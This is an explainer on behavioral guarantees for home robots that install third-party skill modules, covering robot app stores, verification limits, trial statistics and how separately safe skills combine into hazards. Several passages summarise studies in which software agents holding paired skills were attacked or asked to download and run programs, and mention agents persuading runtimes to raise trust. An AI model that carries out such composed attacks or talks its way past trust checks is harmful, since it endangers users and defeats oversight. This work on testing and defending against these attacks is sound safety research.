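# Behavioral guarantees for robots that run third-party skill modules

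## What robot skill modules are and who supplies them

A robot skill module, or skill, is an installable package that lets a robot do something new. It may contain a recorded motion, program code, the trained weights of a neural network, or written instructions. Robots have usually come with a fixed set of abilities from their maker. Since 2025, several companies have opened catalogues from which owners can add skills, much as people add apps to a phone. Some of these skills come from third parties, meaning developers other than the robot's maker and those working on its behalf.

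Under the older arrangement, one company could test the finished product and vouch for it. An owner who picks skills from several developers may end up with a combination nobody has tried, and it is unclear who could make promises about that robot's behavior. Such a promise, called a behavioral guarantee, states how a robot will or will not behave, under what conditions, and on what evidence.

The example throughout is an invented home robot with two arms and a mobile base. Its owner has downloaded three skills, each from a different developer. "Make tea" boils water and pours it. "Hand over" gives an object to whoever asks for it. "Walking support" keeps the robot within 0.4 m of a person who is unsteady on their feet.

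### What the package contains

Roboticists use the word "skill" loosely, with at least five meanings according to *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026). These range from a pattern of behavior inside a neural network to a priced item in a shop. In the survey's comparison, only program code allows all three of inspection, adaptation and recombination. The forms that stores distribute most easily are packaged apps and shop listings, and buyers can inspect neither.

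"Bruce Lee", a martial-arts routine for the G1 humanoid of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, is a recorded motion. According to Liao (2025), in *China's Unitree Robotics Launches Public Beta Testing*, it uses motion-capture data to transfer Jeet Kune Do moves to the robot. A reviewer who has the recording can replay it in simulation and check the angle and speed of every joint throughout. The recording has no information about the room, so it can't show whether a person is standing where a kick lands. Commercial packages are also harder to inspect than a plain recording. Jena and colleagues class them as sealed, and Liao writes of users uploading "trained" models, so a package may well include a neural network that keeps the robot balanced while it performs.

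For program code, the survey's founding example is Code-as-Policies, a system from 2023. A language model receives a plain-language request and a list of functions for seeing and moving, then writes a Python program that calls those functions. A "Make tea" program might locate the kettle, grasp it, wait for the water to boil and tilt the kettle over a cup. A reviewer can read each line, see which functions the program calls and compare versions, but cannot tell from the code what the camera software will return when the program runs. If the software labels a glass vase as a mug, even a correct program could pour boiling water into the vase. Jena and colleagues add that verifying such programs is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some forbidden thing. Reviewers can often determine this for one short program,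 but its physical effect still depends on the scene in which it runs.

Trained weights are the numbers inside a neural network. OpenVLA, an openly published network with seven billion weights, turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its developers trained it on pooled recordings from many laboratories and many robot bodies. A reviewer can read the network's layout and, if the developer supplies one, a description of its training data. But the reviewer can't tell from the weights what the robot will do with an unfamiliar kettle, and has to run the network and watch. In the typical failure the survey describes, the network applies the instruction to the wrong object in a scene unlike its training data, and the robot carries on without an error message.

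Written instructions work when the robot's planner, the component that chooses which skill to run and when, is a language model. The nearest commercial example is OM1, a robot operating system from the software company OpenMind. Robotics and Automation News reports that developers define behaviors and task logic for OM1 in lightweight configuration files. A "make tea" skill could be half a page of text: fill the kettle to the lower mark, pour slowly, never pour while a hand is near the cup. Anyone can read such instructions, which is why the format has spread quickly among software agents, which have their own marketplaces. But the effect of the instruction about hands depends on the language model that interprets it, and the robot maker may replace that model long after a reviewer approved the text.

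### From a request to a motor

Suppose the "Make tea" skill is program code, and the robot's owner says, "Bring me a cup of tea." Speech-recognition software turns the request into text. The planner receives the text along with a list of the installed skills and a short description of each. It chooses to run "Make tea" and then "Hand over", and specifies one cup for the person on the sofa.

"Make tea" now starts. It gets the kettle's position from the camera software, computes a path for the gripper and issues a command, such as moving the wrist to a point at 0.2 m per second. The command goes to the host runtime, the robot's own software layer between skills and motors, which can refuse or change it. If the runtime lets the command through, the motor controllers convert it into electric current. Sensors in the joints report where the arm actually went, and the skill uses that report to compute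 its next command. This cycle repeats many times a second during a movement, and continues until the cup is full and the planner starts "Hand over".

Other kinds of skill enter this path at different points. Written instructions act on the planner and reach the motors only through the skills it selects. A network like OpenVLA replaces most of the middle of the path, going from image to movement in one step. A recorded motion needs no planner at all. G1 owners start one from Unitree's phone app, and RoboStore's *Unitree Launches Public Beta of Its App Store for G1 Humanoid Robots* explains that running a downloaded action should feel the same as triggering one that came with the robot. This is convenient, but it removes any cue that a different company may have written the motion.

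Mistakes can begin at any stage. The planner can choose the wrong recipient, or the skill can misestimate the distance to the cup. The host runtime can let through a wrist speed that is harmless with an empty hand but dangerous with a full kettle. But the runtime is the only place where the commands of all three skills come together before anything moves.

### The parties

The robot maker builds the machine and its base software, including the host runtime. The store operator runs the catalogue and decides what goes into it. Skill developers write the packages. The owner buys the robot, chooses the skills and accepts the warnings. Bystanders are anyone else in the room, such as a visitor, a cleaner or a neighbor's child, who have not agreed to anything. A bystander can also become a user, because the "Hand over" skill responds to anyone who asks, including a visiting child who wants the scissors.

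One company often fills several roles. Unitree builds the G1, runs its store and has published its own actions there. OpenMind runs a store and writes an operating system for robots that other companies build, so they split the role of robot maker. An owner using the simplest tools can also be the developer.

Each party knows a different part of the system. The developer of "Make tea" knows how the skill pours but may never have heard of "Walking support". The robot maker knows the limits of the motors, and the store operator knows the catalogue. Only the owner decides which skills end up on the same robot, and the owner is usually the party least able to judge the result.

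### The stores

Unitree's store began as a public beta in December 2025 with three actions: "Funny Actions", "Twist Dance" and "Bruce Lee". Users could download other people's motions and upload their own trained models. Hangzhou government's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* lists movements for labor, dance and martial arts among the things they could share. The store opened fully in May 2026 as UniStore. CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* lists dancing, boxing and striding as the available actions.

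Published figures for the size of the catalogue differ widely. eWeek's *Unitree Launches the World’s First Robot App Store* (2025) gives 237 applications and more than 1,200 developers in the week of the beta, with 38% of the software in logistics and warehousing. That share would be about 90 applications, yet the same article describes most of the apps as entertainment, and Liao counted three actions at launch. eWeek cites no source for the 237, although it credits the Chinese outlet 36Kr for the business targets in its next paragraph. The other figure, 24, comes from a headline about the May opening in the technology publication Pandaily, reproduced in PulseAugur's *Unitree launches UniStore, the first app store for humanoid robot motion packages*. The higher figure may count uploads and the lower one public listings, and TechEBlog's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot App Store* does mention hundreds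 of submissions during the beta. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but 24 is the more plausible count of what an owner could install in May.

Accounts also differ on which robots the store serves. Pandaily's report and Jena and colleagues list two humanoids, the G1 and H1, and two four-legged robots, the B2 and Go2. CnTechPost, based on the store's website, reported that only the G1 was compatible. This matters for safety because a motion tuned for one robot is not guaranteed to work on another with different limbs and weight.

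There is little public information about how skills are reviewed before they are listed. RoboStore's summary of Unitree's developer manual covers package structure, version management and uploading, but includes no review between upload and listing. Jena and colleagues quote a promise by vendors that "every skill is scanned, tested, and verified", but don't say which vendor made it or what the scan covers. They also find no accepted standard for provenance, a verifiable record of who made a skill, what data they used and how they tested it. The most concrete protection in Unitree's store is a warning, reported by TechEBlog, that owners must keep people at least two metres from the robot during high-intensity routines such as "Bruce Lee". The G1 weighs about 35 kg, so keeping people at a distance is sensible during a kicking routine, but that precaution can't be used with "Walking support",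 which has to work 40 cm from a person.

OpenMind's store supports a wider range of hardware but launched with fewer applications. It supported robots from ten manufacturers and opened with five applications, all made by OpenMind, for autonomous movement, social interaction and privacy. Outside developers can also publish there. Robotics and Automation News mentions no review of their work, but it reports that OpenMind and its hardware partners intend to define shared interfaces and standards.

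Hugging Face, best known for hosting open AI models, has gone furthest in letting anyone supply skill modules. Its store serves the Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot that costs between $299 and $449, and held around 200 apps when it formally launched. Axios' *Hugging Face launches robot app store* reports that anyone can add an app and that an AI agent from the company can generate one. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, built an office receptionist app in under two hours. The article describes no check before an app appears in the store. A robot this small can do little physical harm, but the apps include baby monitors and a tracker that watches people at work, so the main risk is surveillance. About 10,000 of the robots had reached customers or were on their way.

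In October 2025, AgiBot, another Chinese humanoid maker, released Link Craft, a free tool for making skills without coding. According to 青山 (2025), in *宇树科技发布人形机器人“App Store”*, a user uploads a video and the robot reproduces the movement. People who make motions this way may therefore know nothing about robotics. Neither that report nor the Hangzhou government's article mentions a review of the resulting motions.

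Two developments since May 2026 are relevant to who supplies robots and their software. In June, OpenMind helped open a temporary robot shop in New York, where its software appeared alongside robots from Unitree, AgiBot and others. *General-purpose pop-up robot store opens in New York, featuring Chinese makers* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenMind's founder, Jan Liphardt, expects progress to depend increasingly on safety standards, insurance and regulation as well as hardware. In August, Ars Technica's *US distributor of China’s most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026) reported that RoboStore, until then Unitree's main distributor in North America, planned to build its own robots on Long Island as the US government tightened its restrictions on foreign-made machines. Universities including Harvard and MIT had bought Unitree robots through RoboStore, so owners like these have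 machines whose seller is turning to a different product.

### Replayed skills and adaptive skills

Jena and colleagues find that every skill in UniStore is static playback. The robot runs the routine without sensing whether its kitchen, gripper or objects differ from the developer's. They divide work on skills into building them, distributing them and adapting them on the robot, and they report that no skill on the market adapts on the robot. If "Make tea" were static playback and someone had moved the kettle ten centimetres, the gripper would close on air and the arm would still make the pouring motion. The survey describes this kind of mismatch with the surroundings, with no way to recover, as the characteristic failure of store-bought skills.

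The finding covers less than some of the survey's wording suggests. The survey acknowledges that it bases its picture of the skill economy on one vendor's marketplace, and its statement that every skill shipped today is in effect replayed fits the other stores badly. The distraction tracker for Reachy Mini watches a person and reacts, and OpenMind's applications for autonomous movement could hardly work by replay. The statement does fit Unitree's motion packages, which are the downloads that make a 35 kg robot move forcefully. Unitree plans to go beyond such packages. eWeek reported that its founder, Wang Xingxing, expected robots to follow spoken requests for chores such as tidying a table or fetching water, possibly as early as 2026.

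Chores like these need skills that adapt, and Jena and colleagues distinguish three ways a skill written as code can do this. With feedback, the robot detects a spill and revises the pouring code before trying again. With memory, it stores the revised code and retrieves it the next time somebody wants tea. With search, it runs several versions of the code and keeps the best. A few research systems from 2026, including ASPIRE, ENPIRE and RoboClaw, combine all three, and ENPIRE does so on physical robots.

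Adaptation would prevent many of the failures caused by a moved kettle or an unfamiliar cup. But it would also remove the main reason replay is easy to review, which is that the robot performs the same motion in the home that the reviewer examined. After a month of adapting, two households that downloaded the same "Make tea" could be running different programs, neither of them the one in the store. Search adds another hazard because the robot has to try worse versions in order to reject them, and unless it does so in simulation, it tries them with real boiling water. It also becomes unclear who wrote the program, since a third party wrote the original, the robot maker may have supplied the software that revised it, and each revision was prompted by spills in the owner's kitchen.

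## What a behavioral guarantee promises

After a month of adapting, a "Make tea" skill may no longer be the program its developer tested, so any promise about it has to specify what it covers. A usable behavioral guarantee specifies the behavior, the conditions, the robot body and the evidence. For "Make tea", the guarantee might be that a model R2 with the standard gripper and runtime version 4 (body) spills more than 5 ml in at most 1% of runs (behavior) when the kettle has a lid, the counter is level and nobody is within a metre (conditions). The evidence might be that a laboratory ran the skill once in each of 300 homes and saw no spill above 5 ml.

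A guarantee can be absolute or statistical. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates systems guaranteed to meet their specification from systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. The 1% guarantee above is statistical. An absolute guarantee would be an invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment. For example, the wrist must never move faster than 0.2 m per second while the gripper holds a full kettle.

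A success rate has a definite meaning only under stated conditions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a robot's performance as its average score over a stated distribution of real environments. By that definition, a robot's score for "Make tea" can be much lower across family kitchens than across hotel kitchens.

A robot's body includes its controller settings as well as its limbs and gripper. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, changing how often the controller runs, or how much past sensor data it uses, alters the system being evaluated. A software update can therefore invalidate a guarantee even when the hardware is unchanged. Jena and colleagues regard the conditions for certifying a skill on a new body as an open problem.

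*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) has a similar scheme with three components: a safety specification, a world model of the system's environment, and a verifier that measures how well the system meets the specification. The robot's body would be part of that world model. A guarantee for downloaded skills should list the body separately, because the developer can change the skill and the robot maker can change the body without either telling the other.

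### "Scanned, tested, and verified"

The vendors' promise that "every skill is scanned, tested, and verified" looks thin because it leaves out what the robot will do, in what surroundings, and which robot it applies to. It covers only the evidence, and gives no details of the checks.

"Scanned" usually means that software searched the package for security problems. *Robot*, an agentskill.sh skill that helps people build and configure robots, scored 100 out of 100 in a June 2026 security scan for 12 categories of threat. A clean scan is useful because a malicious skill could leak camera footage, but the score doesn't measure how fast an arm will move near someone's face.

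"Verified" may refer mainly to paperwork. NVIDIA uses the word for software-agent skills that it has scanned, signed and documented with a card listing the owner, dependencies and limitations. A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has altered them since, but a skill could have one and still fail at its task every time.

"Tested" would be the most informative of the three if the vendor added the number of runs, the setting and the definition of a failure. OpenMind's chief executive said in Fortune (2025) that "we need good ways to audit and align skill exchange for robots".

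### No harm, the task, and what the owner meant

A behavioral guarantee can mean that a skill does no harm, that it does its task, or that the robot does what its owner intended. People often confuse these three guarantees, but any one can hold while the other two fail.

- **No harm only.** "Make tea" can't find the kettle and stops. Nobody gets hurt, but there is no tea, and the owner wanted some.
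- **Task only.** The owner says on the phone, "I'd love a cup of tea when I get to yours." The robot treats this as a request and brews a good cup, splashing the cat asleep beside the kettle. The owner wanted no tea at home.
- **Owner's meaning only.** An owner with a grudge tells the robot to hand a guest a very full cup, hoping for an accident. "Hand over" drops it in the guest's lap. The skill has failed at its task and the guest has a burn, but the owner got the intended result.

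Researchers already score harm and task completion separately. In *VASO*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) checked AI-written robot skills against formal safety rules. A robot that never moved would satisfy rules such as "stop when you observe people" and "stay below 0.5 m per second", so it would score well on safety while completing no tasks. On new requests, four of the team's improved skills scored 92–100% on safety and 80–96% on task completion.

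*EMBGuard* (2026) describes a simulated scenario with the opposite mismatch. A robot cleaning a kitchen sink soaks a sponge in liquid soap and starts wiping. These steps are right for the task but unsafe, because there is an electric blender in the sink. In the safe version, the robot first moves the blender to the countertop.

Of the three meanings, the owner's is the hardest to promise, and a skill developer can't promise it alone. Whether the remark on the phone starts "Make tea" depends on the speech-recognition software and the planner, which usually come from the robot maker. The developer can offer evidence about spills and full cups, but only for what happens after the planner has chosen the skill.

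### Grades of evidence

The strongest evidence for a given claim is a proof from a model of the robot and its surroundings. Statistical testing comes next, then inspection by someone other than the developer, and finally the developer's word.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a comparable scale for software agents. A skill starts as "unverified". It becomes "declared" when an authorized signer has examined it and attests that its effects stay within a declared list of capabilities. It becomes "tested" when it also passes adversarial tests, and "formal" when a tool has produced a proof that a machine can check. The operator sets the grade before the system starts, and the runtime never raises it during a session. The scale has fixed steps because an agent might use persuasion to raise a continuous trust score.

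Yang and colleagues' system shows how a proof works. It converts a robot's plan into a series of states and labels each one with facts such as "person observed" or "stop". A program called a model checker then searches the possible sequences of states for one that breaks a rule. One rule requires the robot to stop in the step after it observes people. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the offending sequence, and a language model uses it to rewrite the skill. On a wheeled robot and a quadcopter, the resulting plans reached 97.2% compliance with the rules. This figure measures how often plans pass the check, not how likely the robot is to behave safely, and an operator can discard the plans that fail.

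Even a plan that passes has only a conditional guarantee. An AI model wrote the code that translates sensor readings into facts like "person observed", and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in this unverified code can invalidate the proof. If the camera software misses a toddler behind the counter, the plan still passes and the robot keeps moving. The strength of a proof therefore depends on its world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks approaches to world modeling, from using no model, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect, up to requiring that specifications hold in every possible world.

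Testing on real robots can reveal causes of failure that nobody thought to model, but it covers only the runs that took place. Yang and colleagues call the results of such testing "trace-level evidence". In their experiments, even with the best skill developed from this feedback, more than one plan in twenty violated its specification.

Inspection can find hazards that are visible in the package. The security page for ClawHub's *box2robot-skills*, a package that controls physical robots, warns that the skill can buy tasks from third parties and run them on hardware with limited local safeguards. It recommends human approval for every motion. A reviewer can spot such a problem without running a trial, but can't tell from reading the package how often the robot will drop a cup. The developer may well know the skill best, but nobody else can check the developer's claims about it.

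The ranking does not apply when the claims differ. A proof that "Make tea" never connects to the internet is no evidence about spills. Clean runs in 300 real kitchens may also be stronger evidence than a proof based on a crude model of a kitchen.

### Why no procedure can verify every program

Jena and colleagues state that verifying skill code is undecidable in general, and a short argument shows why. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether a skill will ever make the robot pour water on the floor. For any program P that only calculates, we could write a skill that runs P and, if P finishes, empties the kettle onto the floor. The robot would pour water on the floor if and only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended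 the result to every question about what a program does, except those with the same answer for all programs.

The argument rules out a checker that is right about every program. Developers can avoid the problem by writing skills in a restricted language. If "Make tea" is a list of forty movements with no open-ended loops, a checker can confirm that none of them commands a wrist speed above 0.2 m per second.

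Another option is to make the checker err on the side of caution. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) describes an analysis that replaces exact values with summaries, such as a range instead of a number, and computes the largest set of effects a script could have. This set includes every effect that can occur, though it may also include some that can't. If a script generates and runs new code, the analysis counts every effect as possible, and the skill can't get the top grade.

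Limiting the length of a run also helps. If a skill has ten declared capabilities, each call to the system has eleven possibilities, because it can use one of the ten or something outside the list. Eight calls give 11⁸ combinations, about 210 million, and a computer can search all of them. Metere puts a typical horizon at about 100 calls, which is too many for exhaustive search, and proposes a constraint solver for runs of that length. The published implementation relies on exhaustive search, so in practice this step handles only shorter runs than the theory suggests.

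Such methods also prove only narrow properties. Metere's target property is that a skill uses only the capabilities it declared. A "make tea" skill could be proven to use only the arm and the camera and still pour boiling water over someone's hand, because pouring is a permitted use of the arm.

### What 300 clean trials show

Testing has the advantage that anyone can work out how much a given number of trials is worth. Let p be the chance that a run fails. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this falls to 5%:

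(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. A skill that fails in 1% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

A household that runs "Make tea" ten times a day could therefore have a failure every ten days. A thousand such households could have 100 failures a day. Testers would need 30,000 clean trials to lower the bound to one failure in 10,000 runs. At ten trials a day, one robot would take more than eight years to complete them. A single failure among the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

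Robotics papers often report far fewer trials. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), each success rate comes from ten trials. If all ten succeed, the 95% interval runs from 72% to 100%. Comparing two systems takes even more trials than estimating one success rate. According to *Physical AI*, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per system.

The count also depends on how carefully testers look. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before accepting a result of zero events. A tester who checks only whether the cup is full will record no problems even if the kettle passed a centimetre from someone's face.

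The calculation multiplies the same probability n times, so it assumes that every run has the same chance of failure and that no run affects another. *CORE-RL* (2026) requires the same for the exact form of the bound. Robot trials easily violate these assumptions. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a factory benchmark, each job depends on the state that earlier jobs left behind, so counting jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty. Similarly, if a laboratory makes 300 cups of tea in ten sessions without tidying up between cups, it has at best ten independent observations, and ten sessions without a failure allow a failure rate of up to 26% per session.

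A new home breaks the assumption more thoroughly. Suppose the camera software can't see glass kettles, and one home in twenty has one. A laboratory with a steel kettle could run 300 trials without a failure and report an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, while in 5% of homes the skill would fail every time. For a claim about homes, the laboratory's sample size is one, so more trials in the same kitchen would only make it more certain about that kitchen.

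This is why the guarantee at the start of the section specifies one run in each of 300 homes. If the laboratory had picked those homes at random, at least one would almost certainly have had a glass kettle. Even then, the result would be an average over homes like those in the sample, and an individual owner could have a far higher failure rate. *Physical AI* also cautions that such bounds do not establish robustness when conditions change.

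### A knife in an empty kitchen

Suppose the owner adds a skill that chops vegetables with a kitchen knife. The skill is safe in an empty kitchen but dangerous when a four-year-old reaches for a piece of carrot, even though the program, the robot and the spoken request are the same.

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) formally distinguishes two kinds of hazard. A hazard is explicit in the instruction if the instruction and general knowledge are enough to recognize it, and grounded in the environment if recognizing it also requires observing the scene. For example, a request to turn on a switch is hazardous if the switch powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. According to the same paper, existing safety benchmarks for robots consist almost entirely of explicit cases. *SafeMind* (2025) is an exception, with 750 pairs of images in which the same instruction is safe in one scene and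 hazardous in the other, such as turning on a microwave with a cat inside. Limits on motion aren't enough to prevent such hazards, because a robot can keep a knife below its speed limit and still cut a child. As *GuardianBench* (2026) points out, low-level control constraints do not directly measure whether an ordinary instruction has become unsafe in a particular scene.

The developer could make "no child in the kitchen" a condition. The guarantee would then be true, but it would no longer apply once the child walked in. A family would find this condition hard to meet, since the child may come in most evenings. Legit's *Disclaimer and Safety Instructions*, a distributor's document for Unitree humanoids, takes a similar approach. It tells users to keep the robot out of reach of children and makes them fully responsible for its use.

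Alternatively, the developer could drop the condition that no child is present and guarantee that the blade stops within 0.3 seconds if a person comes within 1.5 m. This covers the occupied kitchen, but trials in an empty kitchen don't test the stop. To bound the rate of missed stops at 1%, testers would have to send a child-sized dummy towards the robot 300 times without a missed stop, in varied kitchens and from different directions. If a child comes close ten times a day, a 1% rate still allows one miss every ten days. A stationary knife can also cut a child who grabs it, so the guarantee would have to specify where the robot puts the blade after it stops.

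## Why skills that are safe alone can be unsafe together

A skill can become more dangerous when the owner installs another one. "Make tea" can heat water but can't give anything to anyone. If the owner adds "Hand over", which can't heat water itself, a two-year-old can point at the counter, say "want that", and get a cup of scalding tea.

The injury could be serious. *Impact of Very Hot Drink Consumption Habits, Age, and Sex* reports that people often serve tea at 71 to 85 °C. Even at 60 °C, water gives an adult a second-degree burn in three seconds and a third-degree burn in five, and children burn faster, according to *Water Temperature From Hot Water Outlets in a Major Public Hospital*. In high-income countries, scalds account for more than 60% of burns among children under five, according to Pelizzo, Calcaterra and colleagues (2025) in *Burns in Early Childhood*.

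### Joint rules and closure

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proved that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their combination is not. A capability is something a system can do or has available. A rule lists preconditions and an outcome, and it fires only when all its preconditions are present. The closure of a set of capabilities is everything reachable from it, found by adding the outcome of every rule that can fire and repeating until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden outcomes.

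The smallest example has two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden outcome f, and one rule: {u₁, u₂} → f.

1. Start with u₁ alone. The rule also needs u₂, so it doesn't fire. The closure is {u₁}, which is safe.
2. Start with u₂ alone. The rule needs u₁, so the closure is {u₂}, which is also safe.
3. Start with both. The rule fires and adds f. The closure is {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

In the robot example, u₁ is a cup of hot tea, u₂ is the ability to give any object to anyone who asks, and f is a toddler holding scalding tea. Spera defines capabilities as computational or informational abilities, so applying the theory to physical ones stretches it a little, but the logic is the same.

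The example depends on the rule having two preconditions. If every rule had only one, we could trace any forbidden outcome back to a single starting capability. The skill that supplied it would have failed its own check, so checking skills one at a time would be enough.

The toddler's presence could also be a precondition. With the rule {hot tea, hand over, toddler within reach} → f, the two skills are safe together in a home without children but become unsafe when a grandchild visits. A check at installation would therefore have to assume that a child may visit.

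"Hand over" was arguably never safe alone. If a parent brews tea and leaves it on the counter, "Hand over" can give it to the toddler without any help from "Make tea". A simple precaution is to test each skill with hot, sharp and fragile objects within reach, even if the skill would never produce them. But this doesn't cover preconditions that only another skill can supply. For example, if the family keeps its medicines in a locked cabinet, "Hand over" can't give them to a child until somebody installs a skill that opens the lock.

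Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new. The same structure appears in formal logic and in Petri nets, a standard way to model processes that run at the same time, and security researchers have studied combinations of harmless permissions for decades. The paper's contribution is to apply the mathematics to AI systems assembled from parts. A patent on the method is pending, which may matter to a store operator who wants to use it.

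The paper's conclusion that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design" is too strong. If the developer of "Hand over" made it refuse any object above 50 °C, the robot could no longer reach the forbidden outcome. The theorem still shows that separate safety checks are not enough. They would also have to cover what each skill assumes about the others, which is the purpose of contracts.

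### How common such combinations are

To find out how often joint rules occur in practice, Spera examined 900 records of software agents using several tools, from two public benchmarks. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed two or more capabilities at once (95% interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench, where a program inferred the dependencies, and 36.5% in TaskBench, which comes with its own labels. Two annotators checked a tenth of the ToolBench records by hand and agreed well with each other. The paper also describes a replication on two further datasets but has no results yet.

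These were all software tasks, and a joint dependency isn't necessarily a hazard. In the paper's example, which is harmless, an agent can book a flight only once it has both a price and a visa check. The 42.6% figure shows that joint rules are common, but it doesn't measure how often they lead to something forbidden.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, came closer to measuring danger. They collected 1,520 skills for software agents from the ClawHub registry and used a scanner to label each with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. They then listed ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. The 651 skills that passed on their own form 211,575 possible pairs, and 22.25% of those pairs had a forbidden combination between them.

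Most of these were false alarms. A human auditor reviewed a sample of 200 flagged cases, and the weighted share of real risks was 18.2%, with an interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. This comes to about 4% of all pairs, under a further assumption about pairs flagged for several reasons. The estimate depends on one auditor, who saw the verdicts of two AI models before deciding. Nobody has measured the rate for robot skills, but if it were similar, an owner with ten skills could expect about two of the 45 possible pairs to be risky.

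### What the argument assumes

A closure check can only find outcomes on its forbidden list. Scalding a child is an obvious entry, but people will think of others only after an accident. A broad entry such as "the robot gives anyone a liquid above 60 °C" would cover many accidents that nobody has imagined, but it would also stop the robot from bringing its owner a cup of tea. In the data from Wang and colleagues, the most frequent pattern, reading files plus sending data, matched 33,708 pairs, but only 2 of the 20 audited cases were real risks. An owner who gets nine false warnings for every real one will probably stop reading them.

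Someone also has to know the joint rules. The developer of "Make tea" might declare that it produces "a beverage", while the developer of "Hand over" declares that it transfers "graspable items". No rule will connect the two unless someone works out that a beverage can be hot and that a cup is graspable. Labeling skills correctly is also hard. When Wang and colleagues had an AI model relabel 50 skills, its labels agreed only slightly with those from their scanner.

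Software could learn the rules from records of past runs, but this may take a lot of data. Spera states in the abstract that a number of runs proportional to n²ᵏ/ε is sufficient, where n is the number of capabilities, k the number of preconditions per rule and ε the tolerated error. With 100 capabilities and two preconditions, n²ᵏ is 100 million. Later in the paper, Spera lists the number of runs needed as an open problem. To learn dangerous rules, the software would also need records of accidents, so most of this learning would have to take place in simulation.

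The argument also assumes that a skill acts as soon as its preconditions are met, as a rule does in the theorem. On the robot, the planner must first choose "Hand over" and the host runtime must let the arm move, and a parent may step in.

Two studies of software agents differ on how much protection the planner offers. Wang and colleagues installed pairs of skills that together made it possible to download and run a program, then asked AI models to do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine of its trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. In a control experiment, six models from other companies complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with the risky pair. Compliance depended on the request and the model, and installing the pair did not increase it.

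*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) reports that attacks almost never succeeded when an agent had only one of two skills, with average success rates of 0% and 1.4%. When the agent had both, the success rate rose above 90% for DeepSeek-V4, though it was lower for several other models.

The results probably differ because the control experiment by Wang and colleagues openly requested something suspicious, which a model can refuse whatever skills it has. In the other study, one skill found a target and the agent passed it to a second skill that acted on it. The tea case is more like that study. Nobody asks the robot to scald a child, and a planner that reliably refuses harmful requests may not refuse "want that".

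### Could a central check block the outcome?

The host runtime can block the robot from releasing a hot cup into a child's hand, as defenders of central enforcement could point out. In the theorem's terms, this adds a precondition, "the runtime permits it", that is never met for this outcome. The theorem doesn't rule out such enforcement, so skills that are unsafe together on one robot can be safe together on another with a better runtime.

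But the runtime would need data on how hot the cup is and who is reaching for it. "Make tea" may have the temperature and "Hand over" may have an estimate of who is asking, but the command to open the gripper contains neither. The robot maker would have to get both facts from the skills or the robot's own sensors, and would still have to think of the rule.

A blanket ban on certain objects needs less information. According to Artificial Corner's *From AI Slop to Robotics Slop*, the robot maker 1X has built several layers of safety systems to keep its NEO home robot from picking up anything hot, heavy or sharp. Such a ban would protect the toddler, but it would also stop the robot from carrying a cup of hot tea to an adult.

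### Counting the combinations

If nobody can list all the dangerous rules, a store operator might test combinations of skills instead. A catalogue of n skills has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 200 skills form 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples. At 300 trials per pair, as for the 1% bound on "Make tea", testing all the pairs would take about six million trials. One robot doing ten trials a day would need about 1,600 years. Adding a 201st skill would create 200 new pairs and 19,900 new triples.

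Testing only pairs of skills would also miss some hazards. In a home without children, it may be fine for the robot to make tea and hand it to someone on the sofa. It may also be fine for the robot to hand a cardigan to someone it is steadying with "Walking support". With all three skills, the robot could put a hot cup in a hand that the person needs for holding on.

A single household has far fewer combinations to test. Three skills make three pairs and one triple, and 20 skills make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A store can't test every combination in its catalogue, but it could focus on those that many owners have.

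The closure algorithm needs no trial runs. It gives each rule a counter for the preconditions still missing. When a capability becomes available, the program lowers the counter of every rule that needs it. When a counter reaches zero, the program adds that rule's outcome to the set of available capabilities. The running time is proportional to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m the number of rules and k the largest number of preconditions in a rule. For 600 capabilities and 5,000 rules with at most four preconditions each, n + mk is 20,600, which is trivial for a computer. Because the program starts with all the robot's capabilities, one run covers every pair, triple and larger group.

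If the result is unsafe, the program can find a minimal set of capabilities responsible by removing one at a time and running again. Spera states that recognizing such a set is coNP-complete, which means a fast general method is unlikely to exist. This appears to be a mistake, because checking a given set takes only one run with the whole set and one run with each capability left out in turn. Listing every such set in a large catalogue could still take very long.

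A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), makes the check easier to maintain. It proves that the calculation is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a database query language, so existing Datalog methods can update the result after a change without starting again. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also avoids running every combination. It translates software-agent skills into standard labels and searches for risky links between the labels. In an audit of 2,500 ClawHub skills, the high-risk ones formed a single connected network, so removing one bad pair would leave many others.

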